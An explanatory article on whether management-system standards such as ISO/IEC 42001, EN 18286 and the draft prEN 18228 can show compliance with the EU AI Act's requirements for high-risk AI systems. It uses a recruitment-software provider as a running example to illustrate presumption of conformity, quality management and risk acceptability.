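# Whether quality-management and risk-management standards can satisfy the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

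## What the AI Act asks of the provider and what it asks of the system

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools or safety components of regulated products. The provider is mainly responsible for meeting these requirements. A provider is the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 17 separately requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning documented policies, procedures and responsibilities for complying with the Act.

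Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard for AI. Standards of this type cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, and carries out and reviews its work. The certificate records that an outside auditor found that the company's arrangements met the standard. It may help the company show that it has met some of its duties under the AI Act. Which ones depends partly on whether a duty concerns the company or its software, and partly on the standard's legal standing.

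### How a standard acquires legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has followed what the European Ombudsman describes as the "New Approach", in which legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail. In the AI Act, the essential requirements are the results required by Articles 9 to 15, which do not prescribe a technical solution. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.

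A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but take no part in the drafting. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data sets, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the provider's quality management system.

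Every harmonised standard needs a table that matches its clauses to the legal provisions it aims to cover. In a published standard this is usually Annex ZA; the Commission's request uses the generic name Annex Z. Omitting the table can keep a standard out of the Official Journal. According to a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, this happened to EN ISO 20387:2020, a standard for biobanks that CEN had prepared at the Commission's request, and CEN had to revise the standard.

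After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat anyone who follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers, until the contrary is shown. The presumption starts on the day the reference is published, as the European Commission (2026) noted when it cited a group of standards for digital product passports. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, as it did with the radio equipment standard EN 301 489-13, because one clause allowed subjective performance criteria with no specified limits.

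In practice, as the European Commission explains, the presumption of conformity means that an authority that doubts the product has to prove it does not conform. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that chooses another technical solution has to show that the solution meets the Act's requirements.

The first AI Act standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October 2026 by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission asked for a new standard because it found the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system in the AI Act. The recruitment company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still point to useful records, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

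### Process and product in Sections 2 and 3

Chapter III of the Act covers high-risk systems. Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) sets out the requirements for the systems, and Section 3, which includes Article 17, sets out the obligations of providers and others. The articles do not divide as neatly between product and organisation as these headings might suggest, so one cannot assume that test results prove compliance with Section 2 and management documents prove compliance with Section 3.

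Articles 9 and 15 are both in Section 2, but they set different kinds of requirements. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes as a continuous, iterative process that the provider plans and runs throughout the AI system's life. This is a process requirement because the provider must carry out an activity in a stated way. Article 15 is mainly a product requirement because the AI system itself must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep performing consistently.

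| Provision | Place in Chapter III | What the provider must be able to show | Mainly process or product | Within the wording of Article 40(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Section 2 | A risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life | Process | Yes |
| Article 15 | Section 2 | An AI system that reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Product | Yes |
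| Article 17 | Section 3 | A working quality management system | Process | No |

For the recruitment company, management records can therefore be direct evidence under Article 9 as well as Article 17. Minutes of a risk review, with the decisions taken and the changes that followed, show part of the activity that Article 9 requires. They are not enough on their own, because Article 9 also requires the residual risk, the risk that remains after control measures, to be acceptable. Management records prove less under Article 15. A signed test procedure shows that the company planned to measure how well its software ranks applicants, but the company needs the measurements to determine whether the software ranks them well enough.

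### The reach of Article 40(1)

Under Article 40(1), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, high-risk AI systems that conform to cited harmonised standards, or to parts of them, are presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a standard covers only two paragraphs of an article, the presumption applies only to those two, and the provider must prove conformity with the rest by other means.

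Article 17 is in Section 3, and Article 40(1) does not mention it. On a narrow reading, a provider that follows a cited quality management standard is therefore not presumed to comply with Article 17.

Much in the surrounding text supports this reading. For general-purpose AI models, which underlie many different applications, the same sentence of Article 40(1) extends the presumption to "obligations" under Chapter V, so the legislature knew how to include providers' duties when it wanted to. Springflod's *Article 32 Presumption of conformity with requirements relating to notified bodies* reproduces a similar rule for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before they reach the market. They receive their own presumption when they meet the relevant standards. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission to write "common specifications" where standards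 are missing, but for high-risk systems these too relate only to Section 2.

In the preamble to its request for standards, the European Commission also links the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. A few paragraphs later, it asks for specifications on those articles and on Article 17, which covers quality management, but it does not state that the presumption would extend to a quality-management standard.

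artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 121* gives some support to a wider reading, because it presents standards as a source of technical solutions for compliance with "this Regulation", not just one section of it. The Commission has also cited EN 18286, and citation ordinarily produces a presumption of conformity. It is unclear why the Commission would cite the standard if it could produce no such presumption for Article 17.

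A quality management standard can also cover parts of Section 2, which weakens this last argument. Article 11, for example, requires technical documentation, the file that shows how a particular AI system meets the essential requirements. The European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover this article fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, rather than requesting a separate standard for it. Citation of the quality management standard can therefore have a legal effect under Article 40(1) even if Article 17 falls outside that provision. The extent of the effect depends on the published standard's coverage table. The recital can help interpret an ambiguous provision, but the reference to Section 2 in Article 40(1) is not obviously ambiguous.

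### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it added a subparagraph to Article 40(2), which governs the Commission's requests for standards. The Commission must now also request standardisation deliverables, including harmonised standards where appropriate, to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III and with the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

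A manufacturer of a medical device with an AI component has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. Recital 21 of the amending regulation envisages deliverables that build on the cited standards under both laws, so that the manufacturer can avoid duplicate tests, documents and assessments.

The new wording helps the case for the wider reading. For the first time, Article 40 mentions Section 3, which includes Article 17, alongside the words "presumption of conformity". It would be odd for the legislature to order standards that facilitate a presumption that could never exist. Supporters of the wider reading can therefore argue that the amendment confirms what the Act always meant.

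But the amendment instructs the Commission without giving providers a right, and it leaves Article 40(1), which grants the presumption, unchanged. The legislature was already amending Article 40 and could have added "and Section 3" to its first paragraph. The new subparagraph also concerns only companies subject to both the AI Act and an Annex I product law. The recruitment company is not one of them. Its software is high-risk because recruitment appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, so even a generous interpretation of the new text would do little for it.

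The narrow reading is therefore safer for a provider to plan on, at least until the legislature amends Article 40(1) or a court interprets it more widely. Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, which for a quality management standard include Article 17. A provider that follows EN 18286 can still offer that assessment to an authority as good evidence. It should also record how its own procedures meet each point of Article 17, because on the narrow reading the authority does not have to disprove compliance.

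The amending regulation moves machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write the relevant requirements, including those of Article 17, into the essential requirements of the Machinery Regulation, which has its own presumption of conformity. Depending on how the Commission drafts those rules, a machine manufacturer could gain a presumption of conformity for quality management that the provider of a recruitment tool lacks.

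### What the Commission requires of the standards

The June 2025 request also contains general rules for all the AI Act standards. These rules help readers judge what any one standard can prove. The request replaced one from 2023, which the Commission had based on the proposal for the Act rather than the final text.

The European Commission accepts specifications based on technology, process or methodology. A harmonised standard may therefore consist largely of steps for the provider to carry out, and a process standard can sometimes support a product requirement. For example, a standard on accuracy could set out how to choose a metric, measure the system against it and validate the result, without setting the same minimum accuracy for recruitment software and medical scanners. The Commission acknowledges that a standard cannot always address each intended purpose, and asks for a range of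 technical options that the provider can assess for its own system.

Standards may be process-based, but their specifications must be detailed enough to ensure compliance with the essential requirements. Where applicable, they must also include methods for verification, validation and testing, together with "objectively verifiable criteria". A clause requiring the provider to set an error limit before testing, record the measured error and withhold the system if the error exceeds the limit would give an assessor something to check, whereas a clause requiring only due attention to accuracy would hardly qualify. The request does not specify when such criteria are unnecessary, so "where applicable" leaves room for argument.

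Each standard must also separate the clauses a provider needs to comply with the Act from the rest. If a standard covers a requirement only in part, its Annex Z must list what is missing. A standard that depends on another to ensure compliance must state this clearly and may not claim the other's coverage as its own.

That last rule matters for management systems, which often rely on other documents. Suppose the only sentence on risk in a quality management standard required the provider to follow prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft standard on risk management. An auditor could confirm that the provider had adopted the instruction, but the instruction would not be enough for the quality management standard to cover Article 9. The provider would also have to apply the risk management standard, and any presumption of conformity with Article 9 would have to come from the citation of that standard. The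 Commission expects the standards to form one system that collectively covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43.

International standards can be a starting point for this system, but only if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. If a harmonised standard defines a term differently from the Act, Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails.

### When the duties apply

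The Commission had asked for the standards by 31 August 2025, but the work ran late, and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays as early as September 2024. The delay became one of the main reasons for the 2026 amendment, which postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Under the amending regulation, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. The new rules for AI in machinery must also apply by the latter date. Within each group, Article 17 and Articles 9 to 15 apply from the same date, so a provider must have both its quality management system and the evidence about its AI system ready by then.

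Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission was able to cite EN 18286 more than a year before any provider has to comply with Article 17.

If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. The provider then has to comply in full, including with the conformity assessment.

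## Checking a quality management system against Article 17

The recruitment company already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and before it builds anything new, it needs to know how much of Article 17 its certified management system covers. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, six months before the EU adopted the AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), an organisation that follows the standard must repeat its risk and impact assessments when an AI system changes significantly, run an internal audit programme and have top management review the management system regularly. It must also correct any failure to meet the standard's requirements.

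### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as data. An organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and records in a "statement of applicability" why it included or excluded each one. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with different controls in place, so anyone relying on a certificate also needs the statement to see which controls the company chose.

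In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the new European standard, Smith says that a harmonised standard may not give providers this kind of choice, which he calls arbitrary. The word is harsh, since the organisation has to justify its choice, but it does so by reference to its own risks and aims. Article 17 does not let a provider leave out incident reporting just because it considers incidents unlikely.

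Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with parts of Article 17. They found no match for the Act's requirements on a regulatory compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents, or communicating with authorities and notified bodies, and only a partial match on three other points. ISO/IEC 42001 covers design, verification and validation at the level of processes and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. The organisation can also choose which data management controls to apply. The standard requires the organisation to evaluate its own performance rather than monitor a product after sale. The recruitment company could therefore hold a valid certificate without having a procedure for telling an authority that its software had unlawfully screened out disabled applicants.

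All three presenters work for BSI, a standards and certification company that sells services for both standards, so BSI benefits when customers see a gap. But their findings agree with CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that became EN 18286. An annex to the draft pairs its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists no counterpart for the compliance strategy or for the whole clause on operation and control, which includes post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

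### The May 2024 statement

Smith reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to implement the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final text. The office probably did so in its webinar on 30 May 2024. ANI's *European AI Office Hosts Webinar* (2024) announced that the event would consider whether international standards such as ISO 42001 were sufficient.

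The wording of the slides, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), is a little different. Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, described the coverage of international AI standards as "partial and often not aligned with the regulation". He then gave a single list of areas of misalignment for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the latter of which gives guidance on AI risk management.

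- Their objectives and terminology differed from the Act's, including the definition of risk.
- They focused on the organisation and had little to do with the product.
- They offered guidance more than requirements.
- They left gaps in the technical coverage of the Act's requirements.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An earlier slide contrasts this with a definition of risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an expected result. Under the second definition, a drop in the recruitment company's sales is as much a risk as discrimination against an applicant, so a risk register full of commercial risks could pass an audit.

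The complaint about guidance fits ISO/IEC 23894 much better than ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements that auditors can check. The slide does not specify which standard each point concerns, and it cites no clauses. The lack of product orientation is the more serious objection for Article 17, and the one the BSI comparison supports.

### What the company can keep

Early commentary on ISO/IEC 42001 was more favourable. The law firm William Fry thought the standard closely aligned with many of the Act's requirements and could help with compliance. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says more cautiously that harmonised standards may refer to management-system standards of this kind, which deal mainly with organisational practice, whereas the Act targets individual AI systems.

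Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as high for documents, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation. The CEN-CENELEC draft largely supports their assessment. According to notes in the draft, its clauses on top management, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and a clause on documenting failures and corrective action is identical to the one in that standard.

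The company can therefore probably keep its training records, internal audits, management reviews and much of its document control. It will have to rewrite its objectives, because those in the draft serve a regulatory purpose. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* similarly expects most organisations to adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them.

CEN and CENELEC have also adopted the international standard as a European one, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The new prefix may mislead customers, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites it. Well before the adoption, Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of JTC 21, told webinar participants that ISO 42001 would not provide the presumption and that a "homegrown" European standard would.

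### How EN 18286 gets from the law to a test

CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft of that homegrown standard for comment from 30 October 2025 and published the final version, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation that applies in every sector and offers a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially Article 17". The full text of the draft is public and shows how the method works, but the clause numbers may differ in the published version. In July 2026 Naderi and colleagues referred to clauses 7.4, 8.8 and 9.7, none of which exists in the draft, so a company that compared its procedures with the 2025 text should recheck every reference.

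The CEN-CENELEC draft begins by redefining "quality". ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, includes customers' expectations in its definition, whereas the draft defines quality as the set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company's software treats applicants unlawfully, it doesn't meet the draft's definition, even if recruiters love it.

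This definition is an awkward fit for providers whose systems are not high-risk, since Article 17 does not apply to them. Naderi and colleagues estimate that such a provider could be fully assessed against about 47% of the clauses, while about 37% would need reinterpretation and about 16% would lose their content. A certificate to EN 18286 may therefore mean little unless it covers a high-risk system. Under the draft, the provider defines the scope of its quality management system as a set of AI systems, so a reader can check whether the recruitment software is among them.

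The next element is the compliance strategy, in which the provider chooses how to meet each essential requirement: with a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, another technical solution, or a combination of these. If it uses anything other than the first two, or if a cited standard covers the requirement only partly, it must list the gap in the technical documentation, justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement. Under EN 18286, a provider can therefore choose how to meet Article 15 but cannot leave it out, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out a control.

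The provider then translates the law into requirements for the particular AI system. These must cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency, human oversight, data and record-keeping, along with any measures identified through risk management. The draft requires them to be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must review the requirements and confirm that they cover the law and that it can meet them.

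The requirement "The software shall be accurate" would fail this step. The recruitment company might instead require the software to miss no more than 5% of the applicants whom a panel of experienced recruiters would shortlist. The engineers can design to that figure, and a tester can check whether the software meets it.

Testing is the last step before release. Under the draft, test plans must suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, specify reproducible conditions, and contain "methods and numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. Verification checks the system against its specifications, while validation checks whether meeting those specifications is adequate for the intended purpose. The provider must complete validation before release.

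The provider chooses the limits. Another company could set 20% where the first set 5%, test its software, record a result of 18% and have complete paperwork. The draft gives an auditor some grounds to object, because the requirements must cover the law and validation must consider the intended purpose. But it contains no figure to settle the dispute, and it refers the provider to a separate draft standard for methods of testing accuracy. An auditor can establish that the company set a limit, measured against it and acted on the result, but deciding whether 20% is good enough for recruitment requires a judgement about the product.

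The management system continues after release, with the provider monitoring each AI system in use, reviewing changes and reporting serious incidents. The draft repeats the Act's deadlines for these reports: 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, 10 if someone has died, and 15 in other cases.

### Annex ZA, row by row

The draft's Annex ZA matches every point of Article 17(1) to one or more clauses. The last column of the table below gives an example of a record that would show that the clause is being followed.

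| Article 17(1) | Subject | Clauses in the 2025 draft | A record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 | A list of the essential requirements and the method chosen for each |
| (b) | Design and design verification | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 | Approved system requirements, traced to the Act |
| (c) | Quality control and assurance | 8.4 | Verification results and the action taken on failures |
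| (d) | Testing and validation | 8.4 | Test plans with acceptance limits |
| (e) | Technical specifications | 4.4 | Reasons for relying on anything other than a cited standard |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 | Procedures from data collection to deletion |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 | A risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 | A monitoring plan and the findings so far |
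| (i) | Serious incidents | 9.5 | A reporting procedure with the legal deadlines |
| (j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 | A procedure for answering an authority's request |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | Version-controlled documents |
| (l) | Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 | Evaluations of suppliers |
| (m) | Accountability | 5.3.1–5.3.3 | Named roles, including who approves risk controls |

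Point (g) of Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The table covers this point only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The draft clause just requires a risk management system and mentions prEN 18228 as one way to build it.

The draft table marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph makes implementation of the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size. A firm of eight people may be entitled to simplify a procedure, but it cannot use the table to show that the simplification is proportionate.

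Within Articles 9 to 15, both the draft and the published table cover only the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The Commission had asked for full coverage of Article 11. The published table adds the condition that the technical documentation must contain every item listed in Annex IV of the Act.

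A provider cannot meet that row's condition with management documents alone, because Annex IV includes signed and dated test reports. Even a complete file may contain bad results. The next sentence of Article 11(1), which is not in the table, requires the file to demonstrate the system's compliance with Section 2.

The draft table also had a row for Article 72, on post-market monitoring, but the published table does not. It still includes point (h), so the standard covers having a monitoring system as part of quality management. A provider that planned its work from the draft should now show separately that its monitoring meets Article 72.

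### Does a compliant management system imply a compliant product?

Article 17(1) requires a quality management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". One could argue, ambitiously, that if authorities must presume that a company following EN 18286 has such a system, they must also presume that the system ensures compliance, so the company's products should satisfy Articles 9 to 15 as well. The draft's definition of quality supports this argument, as does a later clause under which the management system is effective when both it and the AI systems in its scope align with the applicable requirements.

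In Annex ZA, the CEN-CENELEC draft marks the opening sentence of Article 17(1) as "Covered to the extent the obligations are covered by Article 17." A provider can therefore use the standard to show that it has the strategy, procedures and responsibilities listed in Article 17, but not that its system has the accuracy Article 15 requires. The condition on point (g) supports this narrower reading, because a provider that had already proved compliance with the whole Act would not need to show separately that it complied with Article 9.

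The clause on effectiveness is more useful for finding fault with a management system than for approving one. If the recruitment software misses 20% of the good applicants when its limit was 5%, that is a reason to doubt the management system used to develop it.

### What the citation added

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Any presumption of conformity had already begun on 14 October, the date Digital Policy Alert gives for the implementing decision's publication.

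The scope of the presumption is less certain. CMS expected citation to create a presumption for the requirements mapped in Annex ZA, while Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" do so for Article 17. Article 40(1) does not mention Article 17, and the draft standard is inconsistent about it. Its Annex ZA provides a presumption for "essential requirements" and lists Article 17 under that heading, but its definitions place the essential requirements in Section 2, which does not include Article 17. If the presumption covers only Section 2, the row with the most secure legal effect is the one on drawing up a file and keeping it current.

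A provider relying on the standard should read the published Annex ZA and check the implementing decision for restrictions. It should also check the Official Journal from time to time, because the presumption lasts only while the standard's reference remains listed there.

A company that provides recruitment software does not need to buy a certificate. The presumption of conformity depends on following the standard, and Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems may verify their own quality management systems under a procedure called internal control. Notified bodies assess the quality management system for certain biometric systems. The recruitment software company may carry out the assessment itself, so Naderi and colleagues are wrong to state, on a slide promoting BSI's testing service, that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

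## Checking a risk management process against Article 9

The recruitment company's quality management system must include a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Management records are stronger evidence of compliance with Article 9 than with any other essential requirement, because most of the article prescribes activities. But a few of its sentences require a result, and a provider can carry out every activity and still sell software that treats too many applicants unfairly.

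The table separates the two kinds of requirement. Its last column shows where CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, covers the same subjects.

| Article 9 | What the provider must do or achieve | Process or outcome | Draft clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1), (2) | Run and regularly review a risk management system throughout the AI system's life | Process | 4.1, 5, 11 |
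| (2)(a) | Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Process | 6.1, 6.2 |
| (2)(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Process | 6.3, 7 |
| (2)(c) | Evaluate further risks that appear after release | Process | 12 |
| (2)(d), (5) | Adopt control measures, reducing risk through design as far as technically feasible | Both | 9.1, 9.2 |
| (5) | Reach an acceptable residual risk, for each hazard and overall | Outcome | 4.4, 9.3, 10 |
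| (6)–(8) | Test before release against suitable metrics and thresholds set in advance | Both | 8 |

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges. The provider must judge first, because it decides whether to release the system, but an authority may later disagree. Article 9(8) requires the provider to set test thresholds in advance and to make them appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A dated test plan can prove that the thresholds were set in advance, but not that they are appropriate.

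### Risk to the company and risk to applicants

Many companies already manage risk under ISO 31000, a general international standard. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the standard's definition of risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI. In both standards, the organisation's own objectives determine what counts as a risk, whereas Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

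The recruitment company's risk register might list "lawsuit by a rejected applicant", with a low probability because few applicants sue. The company could deal with this risk by buying insurance, which would lower its expected loss, but the software would still reject as many qualified people as before. For Article 9, the entry should be "qualified applicant rejected because of a disability", a risk that insurance does not reduce.

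In 2024 Soler Garrido and six colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre made this difference central to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. They wanted the risk management standard to follow the example of EU product safety standards and to cover fundamental rights as well. They also noted that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 as they stand.

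The JRC brief gives its authors' views, not the Commission's official position, but it is useful for checking the later draft. According to the brief, a standard need not prescribe risk measures for every AI system, but it should set explicit requirements on processes and on "outcomes to be achieved", and the provider should show that its measures work by testing them against suitable metrics and thresholds.

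Companies can still use techniques from the older standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000 in its method for checking Article 9 and predicts that prEN 18228 will provide a firmer structure later. A company can keep its risk register and review meetings if it rewrites the register's entries to focus on the people affected.

### The steps in prEN 18228

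The original proposal for the standard, BSI's *AI Risk Management*, called for comparing Article 9 with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 and filling the gaps. It also called for methods to determine whether a set of measures would lead to an acceptable level of risk. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described such methods in February 2026, while a revised scope awaited approval.

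The scope in the May draft no longer mentions them. Providers must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its scope also excludes the management of risks to organisations, as the Joint Research Centre asked.

The draft covers the acceptability criteria early, in clause 4.4. A top-level policy governs how the provider sets them, and the draft has separate processes for residual risk and overall residual risk. Medical device manufacturers work similarly. The consultancy Johner Institute describes a policy covering all of a manufacturer's products, from which the manufacturer derives criteria for each device. One of its examples is a rule that no device may carry a risk of catastrophic harm.

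Risk analysis then starts from the software's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. A customer might use a tool built for ranking applicants to decide which employees to dismiss. The provider identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people are exposed to them. For the recruitment software, training data that includes few people with career breaks is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when the software scores someone who took two years off because of illness.

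The draft previewed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* defines harm broadly, to include any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no detriment. Unlawful discrimination against a job applicant is therefore harm even if the applicant would not have got the job anyway. Notes in the draft also allow people to count as a vulnerable group if their livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, which could include many job applicants.

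When the provider estimates a risk, it does not have to put a number on the severity of the harm. In estimating the probability of harm, it considers people's chances of avoiding it. For example, if a recruiter reviews every rejection, fewer applicants will miss out on an interview because of the software's mistakes. The provider then evaluates the risk against its acceptability criteria.

The clause on testing covers test plans, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. The test plan belongs in the risk management file, which holds the records that the process produces. An assessor should compare the date of the plan with the date of the results, because a threshold added after the test provides little assurance.

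*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the engineering association VDE, describes a three-stage hierarchy for risk control. The provider looks first for a safer design, then for protective measures, and relies on user information and training last. The recruitment company could stop the software from using career breaks at all, send doubtful rejections to a recruiter, or warn customers about the weakness in the instructions. VDE believes that Article 9 sets no such order of priority, but Article 9(5) lists the same three kinds of measure in the same order and reserves controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

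After applying the measures, the provider evaluates what remains of each risk and then the overall residual risk. The overall risk can be unacceptable even when each individual risk is acceptable. Suppose the company accepts a 2% rate for any single cause of wrongful rejection and finds three causes, with rates of 2%, 1.5% and 1%. Each is within the limit, but if they affect different people, the software wrongly rejects 4.5% of qualified applicants. VDE writes that a system with an unacceptable overall residual risk may not go on the market.

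A risk management review takes place before release. After release, the provider collects and reviews information about the system in use, including its logs, and decides whether to act. For this step the draft relies on another unfinished standard, prEN 18229-1, which it lists as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), JTC 21 had split those subjects into three parts by July 2026, so the draft's reference needs updating.

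### Two tools with different limits

Suppose two companies sell recruitment software, and each tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants a year. Company A accepts wrongly rejecting up to 2% of them, and Company B accepts up to 8%. If both tools perform exactly at these limits, A's rejects 200 qualified people a year and B's rejects 800.

Testing can establish these rates. If each company tests its tool on 500 qualified applicants, A should find about 10 wrongful rejections and B about 40. Allowing for chance, A's true rate would probably lie between 1% and 3%, and B's between 6% and 10%. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, and these results qualify. They show that B's tool makes more mistakes, which B does not dispute.

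Clause 4.4 prevents B from choosing 8% without a process or reasons, and the draft's definition of acceptable risk limits the reasons it can give. That definition refers to the level of risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so B cannot rely only on employers' willingness to buy the tool. It would do better to show, for example, that experienced recruiters wrongly reject 10% of the same applicants. The draft also has an annex on objective evidence for acceptability criteria, but the annex is informative, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

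The state of the art could narrow the difference further. The draft bases it on consolidated findings and on what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". If most comparable tools wrongly reject 2% or 3% of qualified applicants, B will struggle to defend 8%. But if A reaches 2% only through an experimental technique, B can reply that the technique is not yet the state of the art. For a new kind of tool, there may be no consolidated findings to compare it with.

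A's lower total doesn't necessarily make its tool safer, either. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are disabled, and they account for 150 of A's 200 wrongful rejections. A's tool then rejects 15% of qualified disabled applicants and less than 1% of the others, while B's rejects 8% of each group. A criterion that covered only the total wouldn't reveal this disparity. Discrimination law applies whatever limit A has chosen, so A needs a separate criterion for differences between groups.

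Affected people could have helped A notice the problem. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) quotes an earlier version of prEN 18228 that suggested ways to verify controls on fundamental-rights risks, such as consulting affected people or their representatives and asking independent experts to review the work. The definition of verification in the May 2026 draft omits this list. A note elsewhere calls consultation "useful" when a provider defines its acceptability criteria.

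Suppose also that neither tool discriminates, that comparable products range from 2% to 9%, and that both companies have consulted applicants and kept complete files. An auditor could find that both companies followed the process even though B's tool would reject 600 more qualified people a year, because the process does not determine whether that difference is acceptable.

Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If B could halve its error rate by retraining the software on better data, an authority could object to the 400 avoidable rejections even though its current 8% rate meets B's own criterion.

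### The medical device and machinery precedents

The sentence about setting criteria without specifying acceptable levels comes almost word for word from the scope of EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices (iTeh Standards, *SIST EN ISO 14971:2020*, 2020). The history of that standard suggests how the Commission might treat prEN 18228.

The 2012 edition included annexes listing where the standard fell short of EU device law. For example, the standard let manufacturers decide for themselves which risks were acceptable and leave those risks alone. It also let them reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which let them consider cost, while the law required reduction "as far as possible". A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and still have to do more to meet the law. B is in much the same position if it stops improving its tool at 8%.

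Despite those limits, the Commission eventually cited the standard in the Official Journal, in May 2022, after it had been amended. iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* describes how the amendment aligned the 2019 edition with the newer device regulations. Under the amended standard, manufacturers still set their own criteria.

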